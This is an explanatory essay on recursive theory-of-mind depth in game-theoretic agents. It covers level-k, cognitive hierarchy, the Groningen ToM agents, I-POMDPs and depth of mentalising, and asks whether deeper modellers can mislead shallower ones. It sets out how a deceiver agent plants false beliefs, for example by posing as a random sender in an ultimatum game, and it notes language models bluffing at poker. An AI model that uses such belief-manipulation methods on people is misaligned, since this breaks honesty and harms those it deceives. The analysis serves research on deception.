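# Recursive theory-of-mind depth and which agents can mislead which

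## Depth of recursive reasoning and what it means to mislead

A shopper at a market stall is willing to pay the asking price for a rug, but she shrugs and walks away. A seller who takes this at face value concludes that the price is too high for her and offers a lower one. A seller who has watched many shoppers do this stays quiet and waits for her to come back. Whether her bluff works depends on what the seller believes about why shoppers walk away.

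Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and predict its behaviour from them. The ability is recursive, because the other agent may have beliefs about one's own beliefs. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts about the world, and reasoning of order k+1 as modelling somebody's reasoning of order k. For example, it could be a fact about the world that Bob wrote a novel under a pseudonym. If Bob knows that Alice knows this, he is making a second-order attribution. Depth here means the number of times an agent nests one agent's model inside another's. The question is whether an agent that nests more models can reliably mislead an agent that nests fewer.

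Economists, psychologists and computer scientists came to recursive reasoning from different starting points. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace one line of this research back to chess programs. Most of these programs used minimax, choosing the move with the best worst-case result, as if the opponent never erred. Researchers then noticed that real opponents have biases and limited computing power, and that a program modelling these weaknesses could do better than minimax. But the opponent may also model the program, including the program's model of the opponent, and so on without end.

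Standard game theory stops this regress by assuming equilibrium, in which every player's beliefs about how the others play are correct. That leaves little room for one player to fool another about how it reasons. The formalisms below drop this assumption. Each starts with a very simple agent and builds up to agents that reason more deeply.

### Four ways of counting depth

The simplest model is level-k, which economists developed in the 1990s to describe how people play unfamiliar games in the laboratory. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, usually choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff if everyone else is at level 0. A level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on.

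The usual illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random players average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15, and the sequence shrinks towards the equilibrium of 0. Groups of people who play once typically average between 20 and 35.

A level-k player is certain that everyone else is exactly one level down. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this certainty with a mixture. In their model a player who does k steps of thinking believes that the others are spread over steps 0 to k−1, and gets the relative proportions right. The player's only mistake is to ignore the possibility that anyone else thinks as far or further. For the proportions in the whole population, Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution,

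f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. They reach this formula by supposing that each further step is harder to take than the last, so that the ratio of step-k players to step-(k−1) players falls in proportion to 1/k.

With τ at 1.5, about 22% of players do no steps of reasoning, 33% do one, 25% do two, 13% do three, and the rest do more. A two-step player in the number game assumes that everyone else does zero steps or one, and so believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% pick 33. This player picks 27, two thirds of the average they expect, whereas a level-2 player would pick 22. A three-step player picks 24 and a four-step player picks 23.

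This bunching of guesses is a general property of the model. As k grows, the beliefs, choices and payoffs of a k-step player and a (k+1)-step player become the same, so more steps of reasoning eventually stop improving payoffs. In level-k, by contrast, a very deep player holds a very wrong belief about a population that is mostly shallow.

To estimate how many steps of reasoning people take, Camerer and colleagues fitted τ separately to 60 games. The median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half fell between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a default for new games. Across 24 versions of the number game, the estimates average 1.61. (Their introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but the median is 1.30.) These estimates vary widely, from close to 0 for community-college students in two- and three-player versions to 3.0 for one group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. In one version,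 quadrupling the stakes roughly doubled the estimate. So 1.5 describes a typical group in a typical laboratory game, and the number varies with training and stakes.

The recommended value of τ may also be too high. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior*, pooled 3,600 choices from nine published datasets and put the 99% interval for τ at 0.51 to 0.59, about a third of the recommended value. Part of the gap probably comes from how the model handles mistakes. It assumes that only step-0 players choose at random, so a mistake by a deeper thinker looks like evidence for more step-0 players. Camerer and colleagues had run into a related problem. In three games from one dataset, many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps leads to. Including those games reduced the estimate for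 the whole dataset to zero, so Camerer and colleagues left them out.

The idea of a mixture is better supported than the number. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had some people play games and others predict their play. Participants often expected a few opponents to play naively and others to best respond to the naive ones, much as the cognitive hierarchy model assumes.

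Both of these models describe a single move against strangers, so nobody has had a chance to give a false impression through earlier moves. That requires repeated play and an agent that learns from what it sees.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) built such agents at the University of Groningen. Their paper, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, labels them ToM0, ToM1, ToM2 and so on, and explains them with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Anna and Ben have both thrown mostly paper so far.

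- If Ben is a ToM0 player, he expects the past to repeat itself. Anna has thrown paper, so he throws scissors.
- If he is a ToM1 player, he puts himself in Anna's place. She has seen him throw paper, so she will throw scissors, and he throws rock.
- If he is a ToM2 player, he considers that Anna may be reasoning in just that way about him. She expects scissors from him and will throw rock, so he throws paper.

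One more step of reasoning brings Ben back to scissors, the same throw as ToM0, because the game has only three actions. If Ben reasons to the second order while Anna is a ToM0 player, he throws paper, she throws scissors, and he loses despite reasoning more deeply. De Weerd and colleagues avoid this by letting each agent keep its shallower predictions alongside the deepest one. A ToM2 agent holds three predictions of what the opponent will do, and over repeated rounds it puts more confidence in whichever order has been predicting well. It can therefore play like a ToM0 agent when that works better, which a level-3 player in the economists' model cannot do.

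The last formalism comes from research on planning, where a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that must act without knowing exactly what state the world is in. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, revises the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this to uncertainty about other agents. In its interactive version, the I-POMDP, a state consists of a physical state and a model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs.

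Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening for the tiger's growl takes 1 off the score and indicates the right door 85% of the time. In the two-agent version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. An ordinary POMDP agent can only treat the other agent as noise, for instance by assuming that each door opens by itself one turn in ten, so it gives old growls less weight. An I-POMDP agent can estimate what the other agent has probably heard, whether that would have led it to open a door, and therefore whether the old growls are still evidence of where the tiger is.

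The nesting must stop at some level for a computer to solve the problem. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents, and so on. At the bottom level, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow "subintentional" models, simple mechanisms without beliefs or goals, such as an opponent that picks every action equally often.

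The computation required grows exponentially with depth. If an agent considers M models at each level, a level-l agent has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary planning problems, which is about a thousand problems for ten models and three levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also note that an agent at any finite level could fail to predict an opponent more sophisticated than itself.

### Lining up the numbers

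"Zero" means something different in nearly every one of these systems. Another system, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), builds on the I-POMDP but counts depth of mentalising (DoM) from minus one. A DoM(−1) agent models nobody, a DoM(0) agent models a DoM(−1) agent, and a DoM(1) agent models a DoM(0) agent.

| What the agent does | Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | Groningen order | I-POMDP level | DoM |
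|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a simple rule and models nobody | 0 | no number | subintentional | −1 |
| Predicts the other agent, but not as a modeller | 1 | ToM0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models an agent of the kind in the row above | 2 | ToM1 | 1 | 1 |
| Models an agent of the kind in the row above | 3 | ToM2 | 2 | 2 |

The rows match only roughly, mostly because the lowest-level agents differ. A level-0 player picks at random, while a DoM(−1) agent may react to the opponent's last move. A ToM0 player learns from past throws. A level-0 I-POMDP agent treats the other agent as constant noise, while a DoM(0) agent works out which of several simple types it is facing, an ability Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi would give only to agents at level 1 or above.

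The choice of bottom agent strongly affects how the other agents play. If level 0 throws rock, paper and scissors at random, every throw is a best response, so level 1 has no reason to prefer one and the whole hierarchy ends up playing at random. The Groningen agents avoid this problem in the same game because their lowest member has habits that the others can exploit. The formalisms also differ in what an agent believes about those below it. Level-k agents assume a single type, cognitive hierarchy agents assume a fixed mixture, and agents in the other two formalisms revise their beliefs with experience.

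An average of 1.5 steps in the cognitive hierarchy falls roughly between ToM0 and ToM1, not between first- and second-order theory of mind. That figure measures what people do unprompted, and they can go further with help. In second-order games at Groningen, Verbrugge reports, participants who had step-by-step training, a clear visual display and prompts to think about the opponent made the best possible decision more than 90% of the time. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) numbers the orders from one instead of zero, so its first-order player ignores the other player's goals and its second-order player assumes that the other is first-order.

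### Outguessing, hiding and misleading

Winning against an opponent differs from misleading it, though the literature often conflates them. A game of hide-and-seek shows the difference. A hider puts a coin in one of four dusty boxes, and a seeker may open one box.

Suppose the seeker always tries the box that held the coin last time. The hider notices and uses a different one. The seeker now has a false belief about where the coin is, but the hider did nothing to give him that belief. She outguessed him, meaning that she predicted what he would do and took advantage of it.

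Suppose instead that the seeker looks for fingerprints in the dust. The hider chooses a box at random and wipes all four lids. The seeker correctly believes that the coin is equally likely to be in any of the boxes, and he finds it one time in four. The hider has concealed information without giving him a false belief.

Or she wipes the lid of the box with the coin in it and leaves fingerprints on another. A seeker who trusts fingerprints opens the wrong box every time, because of a belief that she gave him for that purpose. That is misleading. It also carries a risk that wiping everything does not. A seeker who expects planted fingerprints rules out the marked box and finds the coin one time in three, so against him the trick leaves the hider worse off than random hiding would have. (A hider who foresees this can leave the honest fingerprints where they are, and the recursion goes round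 again.)

Hiding, outguessing and misleading also require different depths of reasoning. Hiding requires none, since a player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random breaks even on average against any opponent, however deep, though de Weerd and colleagues point out that such a player can't exploit the opponent's habits. Outguessing requires correctly predicting what the opponent will do. Misleading requires predicting what the opponent will come to believe after seeing something, and how it will then act on that belief. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi formalize this by assuming that no agent can directly alter another's model, so an agent can change another's beliefs only by doing something the other will observe.

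Misleading an opponent is hardly ever worth the trouble in rock-paper-scissors. Every throw has another that beats it, so a player who can predict her opponent's throw can win without misleading him. The shopper at the stall can predict that a seller who knows how much she wants the rug will hold his price, but to get a lower price she has to change what he believes.

De Weerd and colleagues score their agents by results in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A deeper agent that wins has shown that it can outguess a shallower one, but its score does not show whether it also planted any beliefs in its opponent.

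Alon and colleagues do track beliefs, and they define deception as deliberately causing a false belief with an ulterior motive, which they spell out in four formal conditions. But they apply the word too loosely to one case in their bargaining game, where a DoM(0) receiver turns down low offers so that a DoM(−1) sender will make better ones. They count this as planting "false beliefs" in the sender's "mind" (their quotation marks). "Training" is a better word, because the sender models nobody and only narrows the range of offers it will make.

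### Advantages that are not depth

An agent can also gain an advantage for reasons unrelated to nested models, and simulations do not always separate the effects of these reasons from the effect of depth.

Planning horizon is the easiest ability to confuse with recursive depth, but the two are separate. One of de Weerd and colleagues' games gives each player five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, to spend one at a time over five rounds, with the higher token winning each round. A ToM0 agent looks ahead and saves its tokens accordingly, without any idea that the opponent has a mind. In Alon and colleagues' bargaining game, the senders differ in both abilities: the DoM(−1) senders care only about the current offer, while the DoM(1) sender plans over all twelve rounds. If the DoM(1) sender earns more, some of the difference may therefore come from its planning.

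Private information can give an agent an edge over an opponent that reasons equally deeply. Alon and colleagues also use a zero-sum game in which chance picks one of two payoff tables and only one player learns which. That player would have such an edge, as would an agent in the tiger game that heard growls with 95% accuracy while its companion heard them with 85%.

Then there is speed of learning. Take two ToM0 players at rock-paper-scissors, one of whom goes by the opponent's last three throws and the other by the last hundred. When habits change, the player with the short memory notices first and wins for a while, at the same depth. (Against an opponent with steady but noisy habits, the long memory does better.)

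A fair test of depth would vary only the level of nesting and hold the agent's sensors, rewards and planning horizon constant. The I-POMDP makes this possible in principle, since Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi specify those features separately from the agent's level. In practice, an agent that uses computing power on a third level of nesting has less left for looking ahead.

There are three views of how much depth matters. Alon and colleagues hold that a deeper modeller can mislead a shallower one because the shallower one cannot represent how the deeper one reasons. De Weerd and colleagues hold that first- and second-order theory of mind give a clear advantage in competition, but that a third order adds little. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that an agent responds best when it correctly estimates how deep its opponent's reasoning goes, which would make accuracy about the opponent more important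 than the agent's own depth.

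## The case that deeper modellers can mislead shallower ones

Suppose a rug seller has never considered that a shopper might walk away as a bluff. When she bluffs this way, he thinks either the rug costs too much or she does not like it. Watching her more closely will not help, because he will use whatever he sees to choose between those two explanations.

Alon and colleagues base their argument on this kind of blind spot. A DoM(k) agent considers only opponents shallower than itself, even when it faces a deeper one. The deeper agent can simulate what the shallower one will believe after each move and choose moves to influence those beliefs. Alon and colleagues conclude that shallow agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones.

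### What each side can work out

The shallower agent learns by Bayes' rule. It gives a probability to every type of opponent it can imagine, where a type consists of the opponent's goals and its beliefs. After each action by the opponent, it updates these probabilities:

new b(θ) ∝ P(a | θ) · old b(θ)

Here b(θ) is the belief that the opponent is of type θ, and P(a | θ) is the chance that such an opponent would have taken action a, given the game so far. The ∝ sign means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

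The shallower agent starts by giving a deeper opponent's true type a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one can then make the agent confident in a wrong type. Suppose it can imagine two types and considers them equally likely at first. If the first would have behaved as the opponent did one time in a million and the second one time in a billion, the agent ends up 99.9% sure of the first, though both explain the behaviour badly.

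A DoM(0) agent can't add a complete model of a DoM(1) agent to its list of possible opponents. The DoM(1) agent carries a complete model of the DoM(0) agent, so the DoM(0) agent would have to model itself completely, including its model of the DoM(1) agent, and so on forever. Alon and colleagues treat this as a limit of logic, which it is for complete models in a finite hierarchy. But an agent can still have a cruder thought, such as "this opponent is behaving like nobody I know", and the anomaly detector they propose as a defence relies on that.

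The deeper agent has a different calculation to make. It wants to know what it would gain in later rounds by behaving differently now:

∂V/∂π = ∂V/∂ρ · ∂ρ/∂b · ∂b/∂π

In this formula, π is the deceiver's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), b is the victim's next belief, ρ is the victim's next policy, and V is the reward the deceiver can expect from the next round onwards. From right to left, the terms on the right-hand side are how much the deceiver's behaviour changes the victim's belief, how much that belief changes the victim's behaviour, and how much the deceiver gains from that change in behaviour. The deceiver adds this future gain, discounted, to the immediate effect on its reward, so it will accept a loss now if the false belief is worth more later.

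Because the three terms multiply, the deceiver gains nothing if any of them is zero. A buyer who never pays more than $50 for a rug, whatever he thinks of the seller, makes the middle term zero. Even if he is the least sophisticated person in the market, the seller gains nothing by planting beliefs in his head. So the argument applies only to victims sophisticated enough to form beliefs about their opponent and act on them.

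(Machine-learning researchers know a related technique as opponent shaping, in which one agent chooses its actions for their effect on how another agent learns. The method in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) works on the opponent's beliefs, as here, and not directly on the parameters of its policy.)

### Four conditions for deception

Alon and colleagues count a policy as deceptive only if it meets four conditions:

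- The deceptive policy earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy would, including an honest one.
- For some stretch of the game, the victim considers a false type at least as likely as the true one.
- The false belief leads the victim to do something that costs it and benefits the deceiver.
- The deceiver is deeper than the victim, which keeps the victim from catching on.

A shallower victim always gives a deeper opponent's true type a probability of zero, so any belief it held would satisfy the condition about false beliefs. Alon and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the opponent's "persona", meaning its goals and other fixed traits, which the victim could in principle get right. A rug seller may be unable to imagine a bluffing shopper, but he can still be right or wrong about how much she likes the rug. At greater depths, the deceiver can also manipulate nested beliefs,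 for example by pretending both to be friendly and to believe that the victim is friendly.

They measure the victim's loss as regret, the gap between the reward it receives and the reward it would have received with enough depth to see through the bluff. The victim can't calculate this gap without the depth it lacks, so they instead compare the reward it receives with the reward it expected.

### Passing for a random sender

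To test the argument, Alon and colleagues simulate a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in tenths. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, but neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

The receiver is a DoM(0) agent that believes it is facing one of three DoM(−1) senders. One makes random offers, with all 11 possibilities from 0 to 1 equally likely. The other two try to keep as much as they can and insist on keeping at least a threshold share, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. When the receiver refuses an offer, a threshold sender makes a higher one, until it would gain nothing from a deal.

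The receiver therefore does well to refuse low offers from a threshold sender, at least while enough rounds remain to make holding out worthwhile. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing because the next offer will also be random, so the receiver should take whatever it gets.

The actual sender is a DoM(1) agent with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, and it can simulate all of this. If it opened with a low offer, the receiver would recognise a threshold sender and start refusing. So it opens high, the receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then lowers them while the receiver keeps accepting.

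How high does the opening offer have to be? Alon and colleagues do not print the receiver's belief after each possible opening, but their rules determine it, and the numbers that follow are a calculation from those rules. Threshold senders choose by softmax, which makes profitable offers more likely without excluding the others. At the paper's temperature of 0.1, each extra tenth makes an opening offer about 2.7 times less likely. (The size of the threshold makes no difference here, because it lowers the payoff of every offer by the same amount.) An opening offer of 0.5 has a probability of about 0.012 from either threshold sender and 1/11, or about 0.091, from the random one. If the receiver starts with equal belief in all three, its belief in "random" rises from 0.33 to

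0.0909 / (0.0909 + 0.0116 + 0.0116) ≈ 0.80

The same calculation for other openings shows what the sender gets for its money.

| Opening offer | Probability from each threshold sender | Probability from the random sender | Belief in "random" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.091 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 0.91 |

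Opening with 0.5 instead of 0.1 costs the sender 0.4 once. The sender earns that back in any later round where the receiver accepts 0.1 instead of holding out for 0.5. This makes the higher opening offer worthwhile with eleven rounds left, but not in a one-round game, where the sender couldn't recover the money.

In the simulations, the sender opens fairly high and then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver considers "random" more likely than the threshold types in all 12 rounds. Alon and colleagues explain that a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a run of low offers is never unusual for one. This explanation is incomplete, because such a run might fit a threshold sender even better.

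The disguise depends on fairly small details of how the simple senders behave, such as what a threshold sender does after the receiver accepts an offer. In an earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) describe a threshold sender that repeats an accepted offer until the game ends. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 would then rule out both threshold senders. The equations in the 2026 version let a threshold sender offer less after an acceptance, so an immediate drop to 0.1 would bring the receiver's belief in "random" back down from 0.80 to about 0.36.

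On average, a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more. A sender that offers 0.5 once and 0.1 in the other eleven rounds illustrates the larger figure. If the receiver accepts everything, the sender keeps 10.4 of the 12 units, which is 73% more than the 6 a receiver would expect if it were sure the offers were random.

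The sender has misled the receiver, not just outguessed it. A zero-sum game in the same paper follows the same pattern. But the percentages measure how wrong the receiver is, and they don't separate the effect of the sender's depth from the effect of its longer planning horizon.

### Deception and scepticism by turns

If modelling one level deeper lets an agent mislead another, a victim that models one level deeper than the deceiver should see through the trick. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, follow this escalation from DoM(−1) to DoM(3) in a shopping game.

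A buyer walks to one of two items, an apple or an orange, and eats it. The buyer's payoff is the item's value to the buyer minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer values either item. The seller then sets a price for each, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's payoff from the purchase is the item's value minus its price, and the seller's payoff is the price. For simplicity, the two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

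A DoM(−1) buyer treats the two purchases as unrelated and takes the better deal each time. A DoM(0) seller can easily infer what such a buyer values. If the buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the apple must be worth at least 8 to it, so the seller sets the price just below 8.

A DoM(1) buyer knows that the seller will reason this way. Say the apple is seven steps away and worth 7.2 to the buyer, and the orange is three steps away and worth 2.8. A naive buyer walks to the apple and gains 0.2. The seller then charges about 7 for the next one, so the buyer gains another 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If the buyer walks to the orange instead, it loses 0.2. But the seller now concludes that the apple is worth less than 7 to this buyer, and charges about 5. The buyer gains 2.2 on the apple and finishes with 2.0. (This calculation assumes that buyers never make mistakes. In the simulations they sometimes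 do, and the DoM(1) buyer starts to favour an apple seven steps away once it is worth about 7.5.)

When one of the items is close, within about two steps, the DoM(1) buyer also has the option of taking it regardless of which item it prefers, and it does so. This is more like hiding than misleading, because a choice that every buyer makes reveals almost nothing to the seller. Alon and colleagues measure hiding by how much the buyer's choice reveals about its preferences, and misleading by how far the buyer's actual policy differs from the one the seller assumes.

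A DoM(2) seller expects both tricks. When the buyer takes an adjacent item, the seller ignores the choice and prices the two items equally. The farther away the chosen item is, the more the seller charges for it, but the price rises more slowly than the distance. When the buyer walks past a nearby item to reach a distant one, the seller treats this as stronger evidence of a preference than a DoM(0) seller would, because a strategic buyer with only a mild preference would have taken the nearby item.

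The DoM(3) buyer can therefore deceive the sceptical seller only in small ways, mostly when the two items are about equally far away. It knows how the seller will reason, but if it stops acting like a DoM(1) buyer, the seller will overcharge it for the item it prefers.

This result complicates the general claim that deeper modellers can mislead shallower ones. The DoM(3) buyer can barely mislead the DoM(2) seller, even though it has the same one-level advantage that the DoM(1) buyer has over the DoM(0) seller. This is because a cautious seller reacts less to what it sees, which shrinks the terms in the formula that link the buyer's actions to the seller's beliefs and prices. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of depth level off, at least in settings like this one.

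Alon's 2026 summary of his research, *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, contrasts his findings with an earlier prediction that deception would set off a cognitive arms race. Alon still considers depth useful for designing and detecting deception, but *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) found that too much of it can backfire.

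### A claim that is partly true by definition

If deception requires a deeper deceiver, agents can deceive only those shallower than themselves, and no simulation could show otherwise. The requirement also excludes cases that most people would call deception. Alon and colleagues themselves give bluffing in poker as the standard example of deception in a zero-sum game. But two players who reason equally deeply can bluff each other, and under the fourth condition neither is deceiving the other.

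They would probably reply that the condition is meant to explain why the deception lasts. A victim that notices the deception will stop cooperating, and a difference in depth prevents it from noticing. They could also point out that the 2024 version of their definition had no separate condition about depth. It required a policy that is rewarding for the deceiver, a false belief, and a victim that acts on the belief to the deceiver's advantage. The masquerade in the ultimatum game meets all three requirements.

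This reply supports half of the claim. The simulation showed that a DoM(1) sender would find a profitable disguise and how much it would gain, neither of which follows from the definition alone. But once depth is no longer part of the definition, the simulation gives no reason to think that *only* a deeper agent could do this. A victim might also fail to notice the disguise because it lacks information, has a short memory, or isn't paying attention.

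### A type worth imitating

The DoM(1) sender succeeds because the receiver already believes that some senders are random and treats them generously. If the receiver didn't consider random senders possible, a sender with a threshold of 0.5 would have no useful type to imitate. It could imitate a sender with a threshold of 0.1, but that would only encourage the receiver to hold out for more. A sender with a threshold of 0.1 could still mislead the receiver. It could stop raising its offers at 0.5, as if it could go no further, and so keep half of the money instead of a tenth.

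Alon and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that the random sender makes this particular trick possible, but answer that any other type would work if the victim treats that type better than it treats the deceiver's true type. This condition is often easy to meet outside the laboratory. For example, rug sellers know that some shoppers can't afford the rug, so a shopper who can afford it has good reason to pretend otherwise.

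Still, the simulation makes the deceiver's job unusually easy. The receiver knows which three senders are possible, the sender knows that the receiver knows this, and both know the softmax temperature. The sender therefore has a perfect model of its victim. In *Mind Games*, a set of lecture slides on this research, Dayan's summary includes "critical dependence on DoM(-1) strategy". If the simplest agents, DoM(-1), behaved differently, all the deeper agents' reasoning that builds on them would change too. A real deceiver would have to find out which types of sender its victim believes in, and an expensive opening offer would be wasted on a victim that didn't consider random senders possible.

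### Bluffing without recursion

An agent can also bluff without modelling anyone's beliefs. Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker with two players, three cards and one round of betting. In equilibrium, a player with the lowest card sometimes bets as if holding the highest. A computer can work out how often to bluff by solving the game's equations, without using nested models.

Alon and colleagues could fairly answer that equilibrium bluffing isn't misleading in the sense that matters here. The opponent knows how often the player bluffs, and so draws the right conclusion, on average, from a bet. In the hide-and-seek game, bluffing like this would be closer to wiping every lid than to planting fingerprints. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) similarly distinguishes one-shot randomisation, using Kuhn poker as the example, from deception that builds up an opponent's expectations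 over time and then exploits them.

Learned deception is harder to dismiss. A program that plays the ultimatum game thousands of times could learn that a high opening followed by low offers pays well, without representing the receiver's beliefs. Alon and colleagues acknowledge such cases, citing AlphaGo, a Go program that learned ruses by playing against itself without an explicit model of its opponent, and Cicero, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy that can hide information strategically.

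They add that such systems are themselves sometimes easy to trick, and cite work in which adversarial programs beat superhuman Go programs. In the 2024 preprint, Alon and colleagues also argue that deceivers that learn only by watching how a victim reacts typically need many interactions and a victim that does not change its behaviour in the meantime. A DoM(1) sender, by contrast, can mislead a receiver the first time they meet.

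That advantage is real, but it depends on the perfect model of the victim that the simulation gives the sender. A sender that had to build this model by watching the victim would need many interactions too. Recursion helps most when the deceiver already knows how its victim thinks, for instance from dealing with many similar agents.

A deceiver may understand exactly how its victim learns and still be unable to work out the best way to mislead it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* studies how to exploit "count-based" learners, which go by how often their opponent has made each move, much as a ToM0 player does in rock-paper-scissors. When the game or the learner's memory is small, an algorithm can find the exact best way to exploit such a learner. Another algorithm learns to do this approximately without knowing in advance which count-based rule the learner follows. But the paper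 also proves that against one simple learner, which always plays whatever would have worked best so far, even approximating the best payoff is NP-hard in zero-sum games. No efficient method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

*Readable Minds* (2026), an experiment with language models that play poker, separates two kinds of bluff. A player can raise on a weak hand regardless of the opponent, or because its model of that particular opponent predicts a fold. Models with both a memory of past hands and some poker knowledge made more bluffs of both kinds than models without the poker knowledge.

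A successful bluff is therefore weak evidence that the bluffer has modelled anybody. Play that changes with the opponent would be better evidence, but the experiment is inconclusive on this point. Models with a memory changed how often they raised between opponents more than models without one did, with an effect size of 0.61. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 1.51, so the true difference could be zero.

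## The case that depth stops paying after two steps

The DoM(1) sender in the ultimatum game had a perfect model of its victim. Most agents have to infer how an opponent thinks from its actions, and de Weerd and colleagues built their agents to do this. In their simulations, first-order and second-order agents have a clear advantage over opponents one order below them, third-order agents have a small advantage, and fourth-order agents have almost none.

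They hadn't expected this. They were testing the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that social reasoning evolved because it let individuals outmanoeuvre their rivals, and they had predicted that higher orders would keep paying. (The "two steps" are orders in the Groningen count.)

### How the agents learn

Suppose Ben is a ToM1 player who meets Anna at rock-paper-scissors. He has two sets of beliefs. His zero-order beliefs are about what Anna will throw: 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. His first-order beliefs are about what Anna expects from him: 40% rock, 50% paper and 10% scissors. He also has a confidence in his first-order reasoning, which can be anything from 0 to 1 and currently stands at 0.9. De Weerd and colleagues use these numbers to show how an agent chooses its action:

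1. Ben puts himself in Anna's place. The value of a throw to her is her chance of winning with it minus her chance of losing. Given what he thinks she expects, rock is worth −0.4 to her, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1, so he predicts paper.
2. He combines this prediction with his zero-order beliefs. The prediction gets a weight of 0.9 and the old beliefs get 0.1, which makes 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors.
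3. He picks the best response to the combined beliefs. Scissors is worth 0.88, far more than either alternative, so he throws scissors.

With no confidence in his first-order reasoning, he would have gone by his zero-order beliefs alone and thrown paper.

Anna does throw paper, and Ben now updates his confidence. How far it moves depends on his learning speed, λ, which is also between 0 and 1. After a correct prediction,

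new confidence = λ + (1 − λ) · old confidence

With a learning speed of 0.6, his correct prediction raises his confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. A wrong prediction would have lowered it to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

He updates his beliefs at the same learning speed. His belief that Anna will throw paper rises from 30% to 72%. His first-order beliefs shift towards his own last throw because Anna has just seen it, so he now thinks she assigns a 64% probability to him throwing scissors.

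Here Ben assumes that Anna learns as fast as he does. If her learning speed were 0.1 and she had started from the beliefs he attributes to her, she would assign scissors a probability of only 19%. None of the agents tries to estimate its opponent's learning speed.

A ToM2 agent has a third set of beliefs and a second confidence. It predicts what a ToM1 opponent would do, assuming this opponent has a confidence of 0.8 in its own first-order reasoning. Any value above 0.5 gave practically the same results. ToM3 and ToM4 agents extend the pattern. An agent's confidence in a higher order grows only when that order was right and the lower orders were wrong, which makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent. All the confidences start at zero, so every agent begins by playing like a ToM0 agent.

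### Four games

De Weerd and colleagues ran these agents through four zero-sum games. The first is ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The second, elemental rock-paper-scissors, has five actions, each of which beats one other and loses to one other. The third, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, also has five actions, but each beats two others and loses to two. The fourth is Limited Bidding, the five-token game described earlier.

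In the main simulations, de Weerd and colleagues paired agents exactly one order apart. Each pair played 20 games in a row, and the researchers averaged the deeper agent's score over 500 such trials for every combination of the two agents' learning speeds, in steps of 0.02. Limited Bidding is harder to learn, so they used 50 trials of 50 games each for that game. This required 6.5 million games of Limited Bidding for each pair of orders.

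Scores run from −1, the worst possible result, to 1, the best. Random play averages zero in all four games.

| Contest | Rock-paper-scissors | Elemental version | Lizard-Spock version | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM1 against ToM0 | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Smaller advantage | Clear advantage |
| ToM2 against ToM1 | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Wins on average if it learns fast, can lose if it learns slowly | Clear advantage, but smaller |
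| ToM3 against ToM2 | Small advantage | Small advantage | Good against slow learners, poor against fast ones | Barely ahead |
| ToM4 against ToM3 | Faster learner wins | Faster learner wins | Mostly the faster learner, with a tiny edge for ToM4 | Usually a tie |

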